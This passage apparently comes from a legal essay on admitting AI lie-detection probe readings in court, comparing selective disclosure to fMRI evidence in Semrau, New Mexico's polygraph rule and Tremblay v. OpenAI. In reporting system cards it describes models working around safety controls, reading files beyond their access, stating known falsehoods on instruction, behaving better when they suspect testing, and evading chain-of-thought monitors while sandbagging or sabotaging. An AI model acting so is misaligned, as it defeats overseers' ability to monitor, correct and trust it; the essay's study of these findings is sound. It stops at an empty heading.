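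Anthropic had already followed this practice in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026. That card included a section on large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The tools included sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. Anthropic used them to look for internal signs of deception, manipulation and awareness of being tested.

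The executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card gives no results from the internal analyses, but it reports plenty of bad news about the model's behavior. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that during outside testing the model exploited a flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, is similar. It reports that in one set of tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.

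Two findings about Mythos 5.1 would help opposite sides in the heater dispute. Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often went along with system prompts (standing instructions from the business that deploys the model) asking it to "assert claims it knows to be false" when it judged the harm to be low. If the shop's chatbot ran on this model, the customer's lawyers would surely cite that finding. The developer could respond that a missing safety switch is not a low-harm matter. It could also cite the finding that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and so gives more wrong answers as well as more right ones, which makes an honest mistake somewhat more plausible.

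Anthropic's summary does not explain how the company established what the model knew. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute beliefs to models without using a probe, so a court should not assume that a developer's statement about what its model "knows" is based on a reading of the model's activations.

### One internal analysis, step by step

Work on internals can produce a result that counts against a model, as an analysis of Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, shows. Anthropic wanted to know how much the model's good behavior in tests depended on recognizing them as tests. The transcripts alone were little help because fewer than 1% of those in the main behavioral audit mentioned evaluation, according to the technology site allthings.how.

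An analyst can approach the question by finding the internal signal for "this is a test" and removing it. A common way to find such a signal is to record activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, then subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. To suppress the signal, the analyst removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along v:

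h′ = h − (h · v) v

For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h · v = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times v from h leaves h′ = (1.76, −1.32, 0.5), which has no component along v. The model then continues its computation from h′ instead of h. Other versions subtract a fixed multiple of v, which the analyst has to choose.

The analyst then runs the same behavioral tests with and without the suppression and compares how often the model deceives. If it deceives more often with the suppression, its apparent honesty in the tests may have depended partly on its treating the situation as a possible test. In a secondhand account, allthings.how reports that suppression increased deceptive behavior more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. The reported finding is unfavorable because it suggests that ordinary tests make the model look more honest than it would be in real use.

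Analysts need to rule out innocent explanations for the rise in deception. The direction may also carry a second concept, such as caution, whose removal could cause deception directly. Removing any direction might also damage the model. Analysts can test for general damage by removing random directions of similar size and checking whether deception rises as much. They can look for a second concept by building v from different pairs of prompts. As with probes, both tests involve choices that can change the result.

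This kind of experiment can test whether something inside the model affects its answer, which a probe cannot do. An expert in the heater dispute could suppress the direction associated with following sales instructions and ask about the switch again. If the chatbot then answered that there was no switch, this would suggest that it had the correct fact all along. The expert would also have to ask about heaters that do have the switch, in case the suppression just makes the chatbot more likely to answer no.

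When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, both models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. The company also draws on several other sources of evidence, including interpretability research.

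### OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, makes seven main points about the model's safety, none of which mentions probes or any other analysis of activations. But in *Path to Astra*, also from September, OpenAI says it added activation classifiers, which are effectively probes, to the safeguards of the earlier GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. The overview briefly summarizes a much longer system card, so the omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI has studied internally.

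The overview does cover the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

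These results matter for the honest-error defense because a chain of thought would otherwise be some of the best evidence in the case. Suppose a chatbot's reasoning shows an intent to deceive in 80% of its lies and in none of its honest mistakes. Reasoning that shows no such intent is then five times as likely for a mistake as for a lie (1 / 0.2). If the reasoning shows intent in only 30% of lies, the ratio falls to about 1.4 (1 / 0.7), and courts would have more reason to want evidence from activations. OpenAI concludes that its results show the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

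OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated log of changes. On September 9, the company expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a comparison plot "to reduce confusion". On September 22, it corrected results from a health benchmark that it had misconfigured. The card also names two older security tests that OpenAI no longer uses because recent models score too well for the tests to be informative. Readers can see from these disclosures that something changed and ask for the earlier version. The log does not record what prompted OpenAI to check the health benchmark, a detail that matters when analysts look for errors only after unwelcome results.

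One of OpenAI's security tests gives an automated attacker n attempts to extract harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. The same format would suit probes. An expert could report the probability that n runs on a real lie produce no "honest" readings.

### What readers still cannot learn

Neither Anthropic's executive summary nor OpenAI's overview states how many internal analyses the company tried or dropped. Neither reports any release of probes or their training data, and neither mentions any outsider repeating an internal analysis. If a probe's training examples were released, outsiders could check them for confounders even without access to the model's activations.

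Without a count of all the analyses run, the unfavorable findings in a report can provide only limited reassurance. One developer might run eight internal analyses, get six favorable results and two unfavorable ones, and publish all eight. Another might run twenty, get six favorable results and fourteen unfavorable ones, and publish the six along with two of the fourteen. Their reports would look equally candid, but a reader who knew about the twelve unpublished results would view the second developer's model differently.

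Developers also have to judge what a disclosed result means. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, and readers can assess them because Anthropic published the score along with its reasons. Anthropic does not say in the summary whether it would have treated a lower score as inconclusive too.

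A dispute over Mythos 5.2, though not about model internals, shows what readers can do with more detail. Anthropic had to decide whether the model was doubling the pace of its AI research, and said it believed the model was not. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the published estimate was 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave a factor of 2 or more. The other 68% supported Anthropic's conclusion, which is too few to pass Mahale's filability rule even at its loosest tolerance. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

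Outside testing has not supplied the missing information about model internals. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Opus 5.5's effect on AI research before the model's release. It had ten business days of access through an API, which lets outsiders send prompts to a model and normally returns only text. METR states that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card. The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which provides little independent scrutiny because Anthropic trained Claude.

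### Whether developers have suppressed results

None of these documents records a developer suppressing an unfavorable interpretability result, and none is evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI did so. The Opus 4.7 finding is some evidence against a general policy of suppression, since a company with such a policy would have had good reason to leave it out. But a former employee, a court order or a comparison of internal logs with the published report would be more likely to reveal suppressed results than a developer's own publications.

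Internal logs could also help in an individual lawsuit. If the heater chatbot's developer monitored activations during normal operation, as OpenAI does to detect cyber abuse, it might have had a reading for the disputed conversation before the customer complained. Nobody could have picked that reading with the lawsuit in mind. It would also be harder to withhold as work product, because the developer would not have made it for litigation. The customer would still need to know about the monitoring, and the developer would need to have kept the results.

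## Three brain scans and one conclusion: United States v. Semrau

In *United States v. Semrau*, a defense lawyer arranged three brain scans to help his client at trial, and two of the results were favorable. The scans lacked the independence of a developer's monitoring logs, which exist before anyone sues. Federal courts kept all three results from the jury, and their reasons are probably the closest precedent for a developer that offers a probe reading of its own model.

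### The defendant and the test

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Federal prosecutors accused him of fraud over two billing practices. His staff had billed visits under a code that paid more than the one the psychiatrists had marked, and had charged separately for tests of involuntary movements, which prosecutors said were covered by the price of a regular visit. Health care fraud requires intent, and Semrau's defense was essentially that he had made honest mistakes. He said the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from the insurance company that processed the claims.

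In late 2009, Semrau's lawyer contacted Steven Laken, president of Cephos, a company that sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Laken tested Semrau and testified for free. He acknowledged that Cephos could profit if courts began to admit such evidence, according to Magistrate Judge Tu Pham's assessment of the tests in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010).

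An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use to estimate activity in each part of the brain. Laken and his colleagues had identified three regions that were most consistently active during lies, although other researchers had found other regions more useful. During each scan, Semrau saw questions in random order. Twenty neutral questions, such as whether he liked to swim, served as a baseline. Twenty more filled time and did not count toward the result. Laken wrote the rest with the defense lawyer. These concerned the charges, and each came with an instruction to lie or to tell the truth. Laken then drew a single conclusion for the whole scan from the brain activity.

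On the morning of December 30, 2009, Laken scanned Semrau twice. The first scan, about the billing codes, came out "not deceptive", and the second, about the movement tests, came out "deceptive". Semrau had complained of fatigue, so Laken suggested another scan on the movement tests, with shorter questions and at a later time of day. That scan, on the evening of January 12, came out "not deceptive". Laken concluded that Semrau was telling the truth on both topics.

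Fatigue was a plausible explanation, but Semrau had also mentioned some fatigue after the first scan, and Laken admitted that it could have made that result inaccurate too. Laken repeated only the scan with the unwelcome result, like the engineer who checks her code only after a "lie" reading. The third scan also differed from the second because it had twenty questions about the charges instead of fifteen.

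### What the accuracy figures meant

Laken and his colleagues had reported accuracies of 86% to 93%. In the appeal, *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Stranch (2012) cited testimony that put the range at 86% to 97%, with a drop to 71% in a 2009 experiment involving a staged act of sabotage. Laken also testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem" and labeled truthful people as liars 60% to 70% of the time. That rate is hard to reconcile with the higher accuracies, because a test that caught every liar but had a false positive rate of 65% would be only 67.5% accurate on a group that was half liars.

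In one study, the test recognized only 6% of truthful people as truthful. In his report, Laken inferred from this that a "deceptive" result for someone who professes to be truthful is accurate only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a biostatistician who testified for the government, called this mathematically wrong. Suppose 100 liars and 100 truthful people take the test, and it labels all the liars and 94 of the truthful people deceptive. Of the 194 people labeled deceptive, 52% are liars. On those figures, the second scan was nearly worthless as evidence that Semrau lied, and it was not evidence that he was honest.

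When the prosecutor asked whether Semrau had answered particular questions truthfully, Laken replied, "I don't know". He could say only that Semrau was truthful "overall", and not how many lies a person could tell and still pass. The scans also measured what Semrau believed during the test, six to eight years after the billing in question.

### Reliability under Rule 702

Pham recommended excluding the testimony, and the trial judge agreed. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods reliably applied. Under that rule, Pham found that Laken was qualified, that researchers could test the theory, and that journals had published some of the results, but that nobody knew the error rates outside the laboratory. The thirteen studies from 2001 to 2008 had between 5 and 31 subjects each, and subjects in such experiments typically risked losing a small reward, not their freedom.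 Semrau was 63, while Laken's subjects had been between 18 and 50. Three of Laken's own collaborators had written in 2008 that the technique was not ready for use in the real world.

Those collaborators also noted that in every study so far, the researchers had told the subjects when to lie, so the brain activity might reflect following instructions more than deciding to deceive. The compliance test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* showed that probes trained on instructed lies have a similar weakness.

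Laken had also departed from his own protocol. None of the studies he cited had retested someone who failed the first test. Pham asked whether a fourth scan would have found Semrau deceptive again. Stranch added that a test with so many false alarms could justify retesting anyone until they passed.

The question of whether Laken would have ordered a fourth scan after another failure is most damaging when a party can hide results. In Semrau, the court knew of a "deceptive" result followed by a "not deceptive" one on the same topic. Suppose the test flags 65% of truthful people and 90% of liars as deceptive, and the two scans are independent. The "deceptive" result multiplies the odds of truthfulness by 0.65 / 0.90, or 0.72, and the "not deceptive" result multiplies them by 0.35 / 0.10, or 3.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.5, which raises even odds to a 72% probability. If the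 court sees every scan, this figure does not depend on whether Laken would have ordered a fourth. But if the test flags only 65% of liars, the two results together leave the odds unchanged. No one had measured that rate for real defendants, so the missing error rates were a more basic defect than the extra scan.

### Private tests under Rule 403

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Pham relied on earlier rulings about polygraphs, which record bodily reactions such as pulse and sweating. In *Sherlin* (1995), a man accused of arson took a polygraph without telling the government and offered the favorable result. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, held that the result had much less value because he had risked nothing, since nobody would have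 released a failing result. In *Thomas* (1999), a defendant's family hired an examiner to support his claim that he had no part in a 1,000-pound shipment of marijuana. The same court wrote that admitting the result would have been grounds for reversal. The Seventh Circuit observed in *Ross* (2005) that a secret test "probably won't see the light of day if a defendant flunks".

The argument is that people with nothing to lose from a test may react differently from people who fear the outcome, so the usual error rates may not apply to them. Failed tests may also go undisclosed, which is the same selection problem as with probe readings.

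Laken testified that unfavorable results would never have come out, yet his report on Semrau included the "deceptive" second scan, along with reasons to disregard it and a more favorable result on the same topic. If Semrau's lawyer had hired a different expert for each scan, the protection for experts who do not testify could have kept the second scan from the prosecutors.

Pham also objected that the government had no chance to submit questions or observe, that the scans served only to bolster Semrau's credibility, and that a finding of "overall" truthfulness would not help a jury. Two weeks earlier, a New York judge had excluded Laken's testimony in a civil case because deciding whom to believe was the jury's job.

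The jury never heard about the scans. It convicted Semrau on three counts of improper billing, although he had passed the scan on that topic, and acquitted him of every charge about the movement tests, the topic he had failed at first. The verdict does not prove that the scans were wrong, because an acquittal requires only reasonable doubt. A person can also be truthful "overall" and still lie about three bills, as Stranch pointed out in upholding the exclusion.

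### How a model differs from a defendant

The selection concern is stronger for a developer that probes its model in private. Laken said that about two scans were enough to tire a subject, and Semrau had to travel to Massachusetts for the tests. A model doesn't tire, and an AI agent can run hundreds of probes on it overnight. The developer risks nothing if it can discard the bad readings. The other concern mostly doesn't apply, because a model's activations for a given text don't depend on whether the developer plans to publish the result.

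The comparison between brain scans and probes fails on the objection that one side tested alone. Nobody could put Semrau back into his state of mind on December 30, and by January he had practiced and answered similar questions. Either side can recompute a model's activations for a disputed sentence almost exactly if it has the saved model, the exact conversation and the same software. The customer in the heater dispute could rerun the developer's probe, try others, and test all of them on known lies. A judge could therefore correct much of the unfairness later by ordering access, if the developer has kept the model and the conversation. But rerunning the model would not show which probes the developer had tried and dropped.

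Exact repetition also has a drawback, because the same probe applied to the same activations returns the same score every time, including any mistake. A fourth scan of Semrau would have been a new measurement that might have corrected an earlier mistake. For a model, Pham's question would have to be whether a different defensible probe would have returned "lie".

Probes at least partly avoid two of the objections to Laken's scans. A probe can score a single sentence, and it can read the activations that produced the sentence instead of a denial made years later. The score may still be wrong for that sentence, since published error rates are averages over many sentences. Researchers can also create models whose lies they can verify, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with the hidden sales goal. Stranch doubted that anyone could verify the lies of real defendants, because only Semrau knew whether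 he was lying.

### What exclusion gains and loses

Exclusion spares a court from having to find out how many runs a developer made. It also removes the reward for searching for favorable readings. But it discards good readings along with selected ones, and some developers will have made an honest mistake.

Suppose there are 100 disputes like the one with a 70% probability of a lie based on the chat logs, and that the chatbot lied in 70 of them and made an error in the other 30. As before, the probe reads "honest" for 90% of errors and 10% of lies, and runs are independent. The court rules for whichever side is more likely to be right on the evidence it sees.

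| What the court considers | Lies decided correctly | Honest errors decided correctly | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readings | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| The reading from a single run | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 90 |
| An "honest" reading picked from twenty runs, taken at face value | 9 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 39 |
| All the readings from five runs | 69 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 99 |

Exclusion does far better than trusting a selected reading, but under it every developer that made an honest mistake loses. Full disclosure does best, though correlated runs would reduce its advantage. New Mexico allows polygraph evidence but requires disclosure of every test. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest when a court cannot get a complete record or when, as with Laken's scans, nobody knows the error rates.

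The two rules also affect the parties differently. If a judge finds under Rule 702 that probes are unreliable, the customer cannot use a "lie" reading either. An objection to private testing under Rule 403 affects only the side that tested privately, which may be able to fix the problem. In *Sherlin*, the court stressed that the parties had not agreed beforehand to admit the result. A developer could invite the customer's expert to take part before running any probe.

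The appeals court decided only that the trial judge acted within his discretion, so *Semrau* does not permanently bar brain scans, let alone probes. Stranch wrote that a future technology might be reliable enough to admit. Pham thought fMRI itself might qualify one day, even without a measured real-world error rate, if testing, standards and scientific acceptance improved.

### Proposed Rule 707

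Proposed Rule 707 would add little to these grounds for exclusion, because it addresses only one gap in the rules, AI output that a party offers without an expert. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. A developer could exploit the same gap by offering a reading from its monitoring logs through an employee who doesn't know how the probe works.

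The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 after mixed public comments, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026). The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to show that the system is reliable. The accompanying draft note, which is more relevant to selective disclosure, would have judges consider which records a system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent has access to the system. A customer could use each of these points against a private probe reading. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes one objection to the original proposal, that the cost of technical experts would favor wealthy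 litigants.

The redraft has not gone out for public comment. Outside experts who spoke to the committee in Boston on October 15 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

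## New Mexico's rule that every polygraph test must be disclosed

New Mexico's courts admit the kind of evidence that federal courts kept from the jury in *Semrau*. Since 1975, a party there has been able to offer a polygraph result even if the other side objects, which is unusual. Richard Knowles, a trial judge whose survey Justice Minzner (2004) attached in *Lee v. Martinez*, counted 27 states that banned polygraph evidence completely and 17 that allowed it at trial only if both sides had agreed beforehand. New Mexico lets a party use a private test but makes that party disclose the other tests. The conditions are in *Rule 11-707* of the New Mexico Rules of Evidence, which is unrelated to the proposed federal Rule 707.

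### What the party must hand over

In the usual polygraph examination, the examiner compares a person's physical response to a question about the case with their response to a control question that makes most people uneasy, such as whether they have ever taken something that wasn't theirs. The examiner scores each comparison from −3 to +3, and a stronger response to the question about the case lowers the score. The examiner records the responses on three charts and adds up the scores. A total of +6 or more counts as truthful, −6 or less as deceptive, and anything in between as inconclusive.

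A judge may admit a polygraph examiner's opinion if the examiner is licensed and has five years' experience or equivalent training. The examiner must also have asked at least two questions about specific facts, taken at least three charts, scored them numerically by an accepted method, and recorded the whole session, including the interviews before and after the test.

The party must give the other side written notice at least 30 days before trial, unless the judge sets another deadline. The notice must come with the examiner's report, a copy of every chart, the recording, and a list of any other polygraph examinations the same person took in the matter, including the examiners' names, the dates and the results.

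The charts are useful because experts can disagree about the same data. In *Galbreth*, a 1995 federal tax case in New Mexico, the defendant offered a polygraph result to show he had not known that his returns understated his income. Two polygraph researchers scored his charts at +29 and +32, while the government's expert found the same charts inconclusive. The judge agreed to admit the result, but prosecutors dropped the case before the jury heard it.

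The list covers every test the person took, no matter who gave it. A defendant who hires five examiners and calls only the one with a favorable result must still name the other four, so the rule removes most of the benefit of the expert mining that Gelbach describes.

Until 2012, the list had to include only "prior" examinations. A person could pass a test, fail two more the following week, and offer the first with an empty list. If the old rule had applied to brain scans, Semrau could have offered his first scan without listing the "deceptive" one from later that morning. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court replaced "prior" with "other", which the drafting committee said was a response to criticism of the old wording. The rule still doesn't expressly require the person to update the list if they take another test after the notice goes out.

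### The opponent's own test

Once a party gives notice, the judge may, for good cause, order the person to take a second test from the other side's examiner. The first test is voluntary, but a person who refuses the second cannot use the results of the first.

This power can restore much of the evidential value lost to selection. Suppose a developer picks one "honest" reading from twenty independent runs with the 90/10 probe used earlier. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.14. If the customer makes a single independent run and it also reads "honest", the combined ratio is about 10, which raises the probability of honest error from 50% to 91%. If it reads "lie", the probability falls to 11%. Almost all the information comes from the customer's run. The customer could also make twenty runs and pick one, but the rule's notice and list requirements apply to any party that wants to use a result.

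### Only use at trial triggers disclosure

A party that keeps its test out of the trial can usually keep it secret. In *Tafoya v. Baca* (1985), a defense lawyer obtained a sealed order to have his jailed client, Tafoya, taken to a polygraph test. The order barred the transporting officer from revealing it, but the officer mentioned it to the prosecutor's staff. The prosecutor demanded the results, and the trial judge was prepared to order disclosure if Tafoya testified. The New Mexico Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not discover the results, or even whether the test had taken place, without notice that the defense would use the test.

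Charles Daniels, a defense lawyer in *Lee*, wrote in a journal of the American Polygraph Association (2005) that the result was unfavorable. Tafoya's lawyer could therefore look for helpful evidence without creating evidence for the prosecution. A developer would want the same freedom to investigate its model.

Justice Stowers agreed with the outcome in *Tafoya* but pointed out a possible conflict between two rules. A rule of criminal procedure required defendants to disclose only the results they meant to use, while the polygraph rule, then numbered Rule 707, required a list of earlier tests. The majority did not resolve this. The list would be of little use if a party could omit tests it did not want to use, and the 2012 amendment suggests that the court wanted a complete list.

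In May 2025, the New Mexico Court of Appeals confirmed that the recording and disclosure duties for polygraph tests apply only to a party that offers the test result itself. In *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens* (Yohalem, 2025), an FBI agent gave Stevens a polygraph test during an investigation into the death of his one-year-old stepson. The agent concluded that Stevens was lying and questioned him, and Stevens changed his account. Prosecutors wanted to use the new statements but not the test. The FBI had not recorded the test and would let the defense view the charts only at its office, without taking notes or copies. The trial judge found this inadequate and excluded the statements. The Court of Appeals reversed her decision because prosecutors were not offering the test result. A separate rule requires prosecutors to disclose the results or reports of polygraph tests that the state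 performs on a defendant or witness, and they had done so.

A developer could exploit this limit by privately running hundreds of probes to find a wording of the sales instructions under which the chatbot appears sincerely mistaken, then offering only the chatbot's written answers. By the reasoning in *Stevens*, the developer would not have to list the runs, because it would not be offering a probe reading.

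### Why the court kept polygraph evidence

In *Lee*, prosecutors tried to exclude polygraph evidence as unreliable. The Supreme Court sent the question to Knowles, who held a seven-day hearing and sided with the prosecutors. In one of his examples, 90 of 100 defendants are lying and the test is right 90% of the time. Nine liars and nine truthful defendants pass, so a defendant who passes is only 50% likely to be truthful. The jury hears about the passes, while the 81 liars who fail never mention their tests.

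All five justices rejected his conclusion. Minzner replied that a pass in this example still raises the probability of truthfulness from 10% to 50%, so it is relevant evidence. She relied on a review by the National Academy of Sciences that found 102 studies good enough to include. Since *Lee*, a party that follows Rule 11-707 does not have to prove in each case that polygraphs are reliable. A judge can still exclude a particular result as misleading, but not out of general distrust of polygraphs.

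Minzner's arithmetic assumes one test per person. If every defendant takes three independent tests and offers any pass, about 24 of the 90 liars and nearly all 10 truthful defendants will have one to offer. A pass then raises the probability of truthfulness only to 29%. The list of other tests shows whether a pass came from a single test or was picked from several, which makes the court's case for admitting polygraphs much stronger.

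The accuracy figures may not apply to real defendants either. David Raskin, a leading supporter of polygraphs, found the test 94% accurate in experiments with prisoners. William Iacono told prisoners that he would pay all of them or none, depending on how many beat the test, and threatened to publish the names of those who failed. In his experiment, accuracy fell to 72%. Lie-detection probes have shown a similar drop in accuracy when tested on models trained to lie rather than models prompted to lie.

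A court should therefore hesitate to copy the shortcut in *Lee* for probes, whose error rates on honest mistakes remain mostly unmeasured. It could adopt the disclosure duties and still require proof of reliability under Rule 702. Daniels writes that thirty years of polygraph evidence in New Mexico caused no reported harm, but he was an advocate for one side and also says that parties used such evidence only occasionally.

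### A probe rule for the heater dispute

A court in the heater dispute could adapt Rule 11-707 as follows:

1. Definition. A run is one score from one probe, with its training data, layer and tokens fixed. A run is reportable if the developer, or anyone working for it, scored the disputed sentence or a close imitation of the disputed conversation.
2. Conditions. The developer may offer a reading only if its expert trained at least three probes on separate sets of examples, applied all three to the disputed sentence, and measured their error rates on honest mistakes and on lies told under sales instructions.
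3. Recording. From the day it learns of the complaint, the developer must automatically log every analysis of the chatbot's activations for the disputed conversation.
4. Notice. At least 90 days before trial, the developer must give the customer the expert's report, the activations, the probes with their code and training data, the log, and a list of every other reportable run with its analyst, date, settings and score. The developer must keep the list up to date until the trial ends.
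5. Second test. For good cause, the judge may order the developer to let the customer's expert run other probes on the same model and conversation. If the developer refuses, it cannot use its reading.
6. Omissions. If the list leaves out a reportable run, the judge must exclude the reading, unless the customer already knew about that run.
7. Equal treatment. A customer who offers a reading has the same duties.

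The three probes replace the three charts because rerunning a single probe would add nothing. The longer notice gives the customer's expert time to run other probes. The developer may object that its model and training data are trade secrets, but a judge can limit who sees them. The expert could not rerun anything if allowed only a viewing on the developer's premises without notes or copies, like the one the FBI offered in *Stevens*.

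Rule 11-707 does not state what happens if the list is incomplete, so the sixth clause is new. New Mexico's courts have been flexible about other lapses. They have admitted a test even though part of the interview before it was not recorded, and another whose charts and recording arrived ten days before trial. In a third case, the defense gave no proper notice, but the state had conducted the test itself and knew the result. The courts usually reasoned that the other side had not been unfairly surprised, which would be hard to argue for a failed test that the other side knew nothing about.

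### What counts as a run

Suppose an AI agent tries 624 probes on labeled examples and applies only the most accurate one to the disputed sentence. The developer then has one reportable run, rather than the 624 it would have if the agent had applied every probe to that sentence. Even a list of 624 runs is easy for a computer to produce and for the customer's expert to search.

Thresholds do not need separate entries, because the list contains scores and anyone can use them to work out which readings a different threshold would give. Under this definition, an analyst who tries fifty thresholds on one score has made one run.

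A long list of probe runs can mislead. Suppose a developer has one "honest" reading and four "lie" readings. The developer could add 95 slight variations of the "honest" probe, such as small changes to the regularization, and report that 96 of 100 runs favored honest error. That share would pass Mahale's filability rule even at its strictest tolerance. The listed settings would show the duplication, and an expert should report results separately for each set of training examples and each method of reading the activations.

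### Whether exploratory runs count

Rule 11-707 has no exception for practice tests or tests that the examiner considers flawed. The same approach would suit probes. The engineer who stopped at her first "honest" reading would have to list the two "lie" readings before it, but could explain why she distrusts them. The list would also include any reading from routine monitoring of the disputed conversation.

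Preliminary work on other sentences is harder to classify. A developer could write a near-copy of the disputed conversation about a different heater, find out which probes give an "honest" reading there, and apply only those to the real one. The definition therefore includes close imitations, but lawyers would argue about how close an imitation must be to count. Logging every run on the model would avoid that argument, but the relevant runs would be hard to find among thousands from ordinary research.

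The developer might also claim that early readings are its expert's private notes. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *2026 Year-End Rule Amendments* (2026) leave Rule 11-707 unchanged but strengthen this claim in civil cases. From December 31, they protect expert witnesses' draft reports, notes and communications from compelled disclosure. A probe rule would have to state that scores are data, not notes, and override the protection of tests that lawyers commission, at least for a party that chooses to use a reading.

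### How an omitted run could come to light

Tafoya's lawyer needed a judge's order and an officer's help to have his client tested, and the officer told others about the test. Running a probe involves far fewer people. Once an engineer has saved the activations for the disputed sentence, she can apply any number of linear probes to them on a laptop, because each score is only a weighted sum. The developer might have a record of a single access to the model and none of the runs that followed.

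Some traces may remain, and the customer's lawyers can look for them by questioning engineers under oath, comparing the log with the dates of files and messages, and asking why an agent's record has gaps. These methods would not reliably catch someone who copied the activations to a private computer.

The second-test clause offers better protection, because the customer can repeat a hidden run without knowing it took place. Suppose the developer applied five published probes, got four "lie" readings and disclosed only the "honest" one. The customer's expert could apply the same five probes to the same activations and show the court all five scores. But the expert could not repeat a run that used a probe the developer had trained on its own unpublished examples, and the customer would need to be able to afford an expert.

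## Unfavorable test results withheld in Tremblay v. OpenAI and Concord v. Anthropic

New Mexico's disclosure rule covers only polygraphs. For tests of AI models, federal judges have had to apply general rules about litigation files. They have done this most fully in two California copyright cases. In both, the copyright owners tested a chatbot, relied on the results that helped them and withheld the rest. The developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, demanded all the results, as the customer in the heater dispute would.

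### Tremblay v. OpenAI

Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman, Michael Chabon and other writers accused OpenAI of copying their books to train ChatGPT. Their lawyers had ChatGPT summarize the books and attached some of the summaries to the complaint as proof of copying. *Uncharted Waters* (Zolner and Farrior, 2025) recounts that the writers offered OpenAI the prompts behind those summaries, but not the tests that had failed to support their claim. OpenAI called the results "cherry-picked".

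The writers argued that the other tests were work product. How strongly Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 protects such material depends on its content:

- Fact work product records information, such as an investigator's measurements. The other side can get it by showing a substantial need and that it cannot obtain an equivalent without undue hardship.
- Opinion work product reveals a lawyer's impressions, conclusions or legal theories. The other side can get it only if those impressions are themselves at issue in the case and the need is compelling.

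A party can waive either protection by relying on part of the material. Courts describe this as a ban on using a privilege as both sword and shield. If a party relies on fact work product, the waiver can extend to undisclosed material on the same subject, but a waiver of opinion work product rarely extends that far.

In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the writers to hand over everything, including their account settings. (Magistrate judges decide many pretrial disputes in federal court, and a party can object to their rulings before a district judge.) Illman considered the settings and failed tests "bare facts". Even if they revealed the lawyers' thinking, he said, the writers had waived protection by putting so many of their results in the complaint. The writers argued that OpenAI could run its own tests on ChatGPT, but Illman answered that OpenAI could not replicate theirs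 without the exact prompts and settings, according to extracts in eDiscovery Today.

District Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin reversed Illman in August. She reasoned that because the lawyers had written the prompts, the prompts revealed their opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore had to show that those opinions were at issue and that its need for the material was compelling, and it had shown neither. Illman had found only that the failed tests would probably help OpenAI understand the successful ones. The waiver covered the prompts that supported the complaint but, as McGuireWoods (2024) explained, not the undisclosed ones. That October, a federal court in New York denied a similar request in *New York Times v. Microsoft* but did not rule out a later one.

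Martinez-Olguin's reasoning is more convincing for prompts than for results. A carefully worded prompt may reveal a lawyer's strategy, but the bare fact that 40 of 50 prompts failed reveals very little.

### Concord v. Anthropic

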